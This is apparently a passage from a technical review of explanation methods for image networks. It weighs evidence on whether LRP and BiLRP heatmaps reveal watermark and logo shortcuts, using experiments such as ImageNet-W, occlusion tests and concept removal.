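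On pictures without the watermark, the area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The next table gives the values for pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Trained on confounded pictures | Trained on balanced pictures | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
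| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The edge filter in the last row marks sudden changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its results are about the same as most of the heatmap methods' results. The highest values come from networks trained on data without the watermark.

Across all three kinds of training, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (confounded versus balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow visual salience, meaning bright areas and sharp contrasts, and show little about what the network has learned.

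The 2% to 3% somewhat overstates the case because it pools marked and unmarked pictures, and training could hardly make a difference on the unmarked ones. The published means and standard errors imply that training explained roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among marked pictures alone. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark raised the value by about 1.0 for confounded networks and 0.7 for balanced ones. Someone could detect that difference with thousands of maps and a balanced network for comparison, but not from a few maps of one network, which is how people usually use heatmaps.

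### Two meanings of reliance

The watermark disturbed the output of networks trained without it, and their AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures and 0.85 on confounded ones. A heatmap that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what affected a particular output, even though the network never learned to connect the watermark with dogs.

The balanced networks are better evidence because the watermark barely affected their accuracy, yet its pixels got 1.7 times the average importance. One possible reason is that the network has to process the watermark to cancel its effect on the fur behind it. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. The network uses it in the computation, but not as evidence for either class. They warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark as a suppressor could make it worse.

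They also question the horse example, since a bright watermark might have stood out in the heatmap whether or not the classifier used it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion by cutting and pasting the watermark, and that result holds even if the heatmap was weak evidence.

### Inverting the colour code

To find out what kind of salience matters, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were just as accurate. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except for networks trained without the watermark, which showed no visible change.

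A neuron with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose one pixel belongs to a white watermark and has the value 0.9, and the other belongs to dark fur and has the value 0.3. If the neuron adds them, its output is 1.2, and LRP-ε assigns 0.9 to the watermark and 0.3 to the fur. If the pixel values are inverted, they become 0.1 and 0.7, and a neuron that subtracts both from 2 also outputs 1.2. LRP-ε now assigns −0.1 to the watermark and −0.7 to the fur. Ignoring signs, the watermark has gone from three times as important as the fur to one seventh as important, although the neuron responds to the picture exactly as before.

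LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark after the inversion, as the edge filter did. So "salience" covers at least two effects, one of brightness and one of edges. The two variants of LRP produced opposite results on the same images.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUC of networks trained with brightness as a clue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness stopped predicting the class, so they had relied on it heavily. Four of the five methods assigned brightness more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, came closer to the desired result, because it assigned brightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use it.

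### What carries over to BiLRP

BiLRP multiplies two LRP maps, so it could amplify this weakness. The watermark in the cat and dog pictures covers about 12% of the image. If its importance is twice the average, it gets 24% of a map's total. In the product of two such maps, the pair formed by the two watermarks gets 0.24² = 5.8%, four times the 0.12² = 1.4% it would get if importance were spread evenly. Leaving out the weakest pairs, as the published BiLRP figures do, makes the strongest ones look even more dominant.

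The method also offers some protection, because BiLRP keeps signs, which Clark and colleagues ignored, and sums the products over all dimensions of the representation. If the marks in two pictures have shares of 2 and 2 in one dimension and 2 and −2 in another, the products are 4 and −4, which cancel. The mark–mark pair therefore gets a large total only if the encoder responds to both marks in a similar way. The protection is only partial, because any two pieces of bright lettering may activate the same edge detectors.

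Several other differences make it unclear how far the result transfers. Clark and colleagues tested classifiers with only three convolutional layers, while the encoders are much deeper. Their heatmaps each explained a single picture, whereas BiLRP explains a score for two pictures. They also used pixel values from 0 to 1, but common encoders subtract an average colour first, so mid-tones are near zero and very dark and very light pixels are both far from it. Finally, Kauffmann and colleagues used the default settings of their LRP software without naming the propagation rules, so it is unclear which of the two LRP variants their maps resemble more.

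The heatmaps of the downstream classifiers, which highlighted annotations on X-rays and the logo on trucks, are ordinary LRP maps. They are closer than BiLRP to what Clark and colleagues tested, so the criticism applies to them more directly.

### The trucks as a comparison

The truck pictures provide the best evidence that salience alone does not explain the highlighting. With the same procedure, BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but not for SimCLR, Barlow Twins or the supervised baseline. The logo was equally bright and sharp-edged in every case, so the four explanations would have been similar if only salience mattered. In the cat and dog experiment, by contrast, the watermark stood out in the explanations for every network the researchers examined.

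The fish pictures point the same way, since the highlighted regions again differed between networks.

This doesn't rule out every error in the heatmaps. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 ends in an attention layer that the other three networks lack, and LRP might handle it differently. The examples are few, and the researchers selected them. But CLIP's classifier was also the only one that lost much accuracy when the researchers added the logo, and that test doesn't use heatmaps. The heatmaps and the accuracy test agree for the trucks, so it is safe to conclude that CLIP responds to the logo.

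The X-ray explanations have no such support. Kauffmann and colleagues explained only PubMedCLIP, and a map might highlight light letters on a dark background for any network. Running the original CLIP and a supervised network on the same pairs of scans would have been easy. If the maps for all three had highlighted the annotations, they would have been weak evidence about PubMedCLIP. The claim that text drives PubMedCLIP's similarity scores is plausible, mainly because CLIP has the same weakness, but the X-ray explanations support it less than they seem to.

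### Covering the mark

A more direct test is to cover the mark in one picture and measure how far the similarity score falls. Suppose two truck pictures have a score of 50 and BiLRP divides it like this:

| | Logo in B | Truck in B |
|---|---|---|
| Logo in A | 30 | 4 |
| Truck in A | 4 | 12 |

Covering the logo in picture A should remove the whole first row, so the score should drop by 34, from 50 to 16. If it drops only to 46, the explanation assigned far too much of the score to the logo.

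Covering the logos one at a time and then together also isolates the contribution of the pair. If the score falls from 50 to 16 with either logo covered and to 12 with both covered, the pair contributes 50 − 16 − 16 + 12 = 30, which matches the table. In a real network, the numbers will rarely match this closely. For example, a neuron that responds equally well to a logo or a truck may not change when only the logo is covered.

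The test needs two controls. One is to cover a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture, because any patch degrades the representation somewhat. The other is to measure the score between A and a truck picture without a logo. If covering the logo in A lowers this score by the same proportion as the original score, the patch has weakened A's whole representation, and the match between the logos explains little of the drop.

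The choice of patch matters too. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) made collages of four small pictures, covered one picture in various ways, and measured how unusual the resulting representation was. For a ResNet-50, random noise was the worst filling, with a score of 2.08, while black, white, grey, blurred and average-coloured patches all scored around 1.3. It would be sensible to try several fillings and trust only a drop that appears with all of them.

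Kauffmann and colleagues report no covering test for their pairs of X-rays, trucks or fish. Their truck experiment shows the logo's effect on one classifier, but not how much of any similarity score depended on the logo. Lin and colleagues ran a covering test with a control on CLIP, but they tested pictures paired with captions, not with other pictures. Running the same test on the published pairs would take very little work, since all the encoders and pictures are public.

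### A watermark on every ImageNet picture

A larger-scale way to test for reliance is to add a watermark to every test picture and see whether the model's answers change. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) did this for a wide range of models in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They had noticed that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures across all classes.

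Their test set, ImageNet-W, is the ImageNet validation set with a transparent watermark in the centre of every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". Models reacted to it even though the watermarks in the training data have different wording, so the researchers think a watermark's presence matters more than its content.

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give, in percentage points, the change in accuracy on real cartons and the rise in the average probability of "carton" over all pictures.

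| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on real cartons | Rise in probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 with linear classifier | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 | 2.94 |
| ViT-L/16, trained with labels | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP without further training | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
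| ViT-H/14, CLIP without further training | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE retrained with labels | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |

MoCo v3 learns by matching altered copies of a picture, much like SimCLR, while MAE learns by filling in hidden parts. The ViT models are transformers of different sizes.

The order of the models by loss is nearly the reverse of that in the truck experiment. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels was hardly affected by the truck logo but lost more than a quarter of all its answers with the watermark. CLIP had the largest loss with the truck logo and one of the smallest with the watermark.

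Part of the reversal comes from the design of the two tests. The CLIP models in the table are transformers, and the ViT-L trained with labels also lost far less than the ResNet-50. The CLIP models also classify by comparing pictures with phrases, so they had no labelled training that could teach them to connect a mark with a class, as the classifier in the truck experiment did. Li and colleagues still found some carton effect in CLIP, and they note that carton pictures in LAION carry watermarks too.

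The main comparison does not include SimCLR or Barlow Twins, but the result for MoCo v3 is a reason to be cautious about them. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that they suppress the truck logo because random crops often miss the corner. If so, they could still be sensitive to a watermark across the middle, which survives most crops. Testing them on ImageNet-W, and on a version with the watermark in a corner, would show whether the watermark's position matters.

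The overall drop in accuracy can overstate reliance on the carton shortcut, because the watermark also covers part of the object. For the ResNet-50 trained with labels, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the lost answers probably did not become "carton". For CLIP, the probability hardly changed. The change on real cartons is more specific evidence of the shortcut, because writing over a carton should make it harder to recognise, yet every model in the table did better. However, there are only 50 such pictures, and CLIP's gain of 12 points is only six pictures.

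*Mark My Words* found many ImageNet classes besides "carton" that respond to Chinese watermarks, and all the networks it tested were sensitive to these watermarks. Leaving out the most sensitive parts of the representation reduced the problem without a significant loss of accuracy, much as removing feature maps did for CLIP and the truck logo.

Medical images allow the same kind of test. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* assigned a different symbol to each of five X-ray findings and used two test sets. In one, the symbol appeared on scans with the finding, and in the other it appeared on scans without it. A classifier that depends on the symbol does very well on the first set and very badly on the second. A similar pair of test sets, with GitHub-style and NIH-style annotations swapped between scans, would show how much the PubMedCLIP classifier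 depends on text.

Adding and removing watermarks can also show how a network behaves when it has more than one shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark, so that the background and the watermark each usually predicted the type of bird. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 98.9% accurate on pictures like those in training but only 66.5% accurate on the worst-affected group. Training it to ignore only the background made it depend more on the watermark, and its accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

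### Later methods for explaining similarity

Since 2024, other researchers have developed methods that change the input or the representation and measure the effect on the score, instead of tracing relevance backwards. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* in effect automates the covering test. It hides random sets of image patches and words, computes the similarity for each combination, and finds the values $e$ that best fit

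$$\text{similarity} \approx e_0 + \sum_i e_i + \sum_{i<j} e_{ij} ,$$

where the sums run over the parts that remain visible. A large $e_{ij}$ means that parts $i$ and $j$ raise the score together by more than they do separately. A setting controls how much of the input stays visible, because a picture with most of its patches hidden no longer resembles anything the encoder was trained on. The method also saves work by encoding pictures and texts separately. A hundred masked pictures and a hundred masked texts take 200 runs of the encoders but give 10,000 similarities.

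This procedure doesn't need either input to be text, so it could also explain the similarity of two truck pictures. Its results would be a good check on BiLRP because they come from measured changes in the score. They would still have some error, because hidden patches can still produce unusual representations.

Roberts and colleagues write each representation as a sum of learned directions, called concepts, and remove concepts instead of hiding pixels. They remove one concept at a time from each picture in turn and add the two drops in similarity. Suppose two pictures both have the representation (3, 1), where the first number represents text and the second the object. Removing the text from either picture lowers the dot product from 10 to 1, so text gets 9 + 9 = 18, and the object gets 1 + 1 = 2. The total is twice the original dot product because the method counts each concept once for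 each picture. Removing concepts produced less unusual representations than covering pixels did, with a score of 0.86 for the ResNet-50 mentioned above.

Neither paper returns to the truck, fish or X-ray pairs, but Roberts and colleagues found something similar. They explained why DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, gave a high similarity to a striped shirt and a striped blouse. Stripes were the most important concept, but another of the top five seemed to be the contrast between a garment and its background. Someone searching for similar clothes would not want the background to matter. The researchers suggest removing this concept or retraining the encoder to reduce its influence, though they don't show that the concept leads to wrong search results. This case is milder than the logo because stripes, the main reason for the similarity, are a proper basis for comparing clothes.

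Removing a concept is not harmless either. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared many ways of finding the direction $v$ that stands for a concept such as a watermark, using pairs of pictures with and without it. They then replaced a representation $h$ with

$$h - (v \cdot h)\, v ,$$

which removes everything along that direction. A linear support vector machine was especially good at finding directions that separated the two kinds of picture. But removing those directions still affected classification of pictures that had no such concept in the first place. A drop in similarity after such a removal may therefore come partly from other features that share the direction.

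### Finding a mark that nobody has labelled

Every test that covers, swaps or adds a mark requires someone to suspect the mark first. Most of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender (2026) compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* need labels showing which training pictures contain the misleading feature. Such labels rarely exist, and adding them by hand is often infeasible.

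The main automatic alternative is to cluster LRP maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the horse pictures. Delzer and Bender found that clustering works poorly when the misleading feature is complex or very few pictures break the pattern. They know of no broadly suitable replacement apart from manual labelling.

The criticism by Clark and colleagues matters less for this purpose. If LRP maps highlight a bright watermark whether or not the network uses it, clustering them can still separate the pictures with the watermark from those without it, so a person knows what to cover or paste. But a map driven by salience could miss features that do not stand out, such as a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-rays, even when the network depends on them.

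Correction methods that use explanations generally did better than those that do not. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training pictures altered just enough to reverse the network's decision, was the most consistent. Bender helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even with a good method, Delzer and Bender found it hard to choose the right settings. For example, when nearly all the horse pictures in the validation data carry a watermark, there are too few without one to tell reliably which version of the network has stopped using the watermark.
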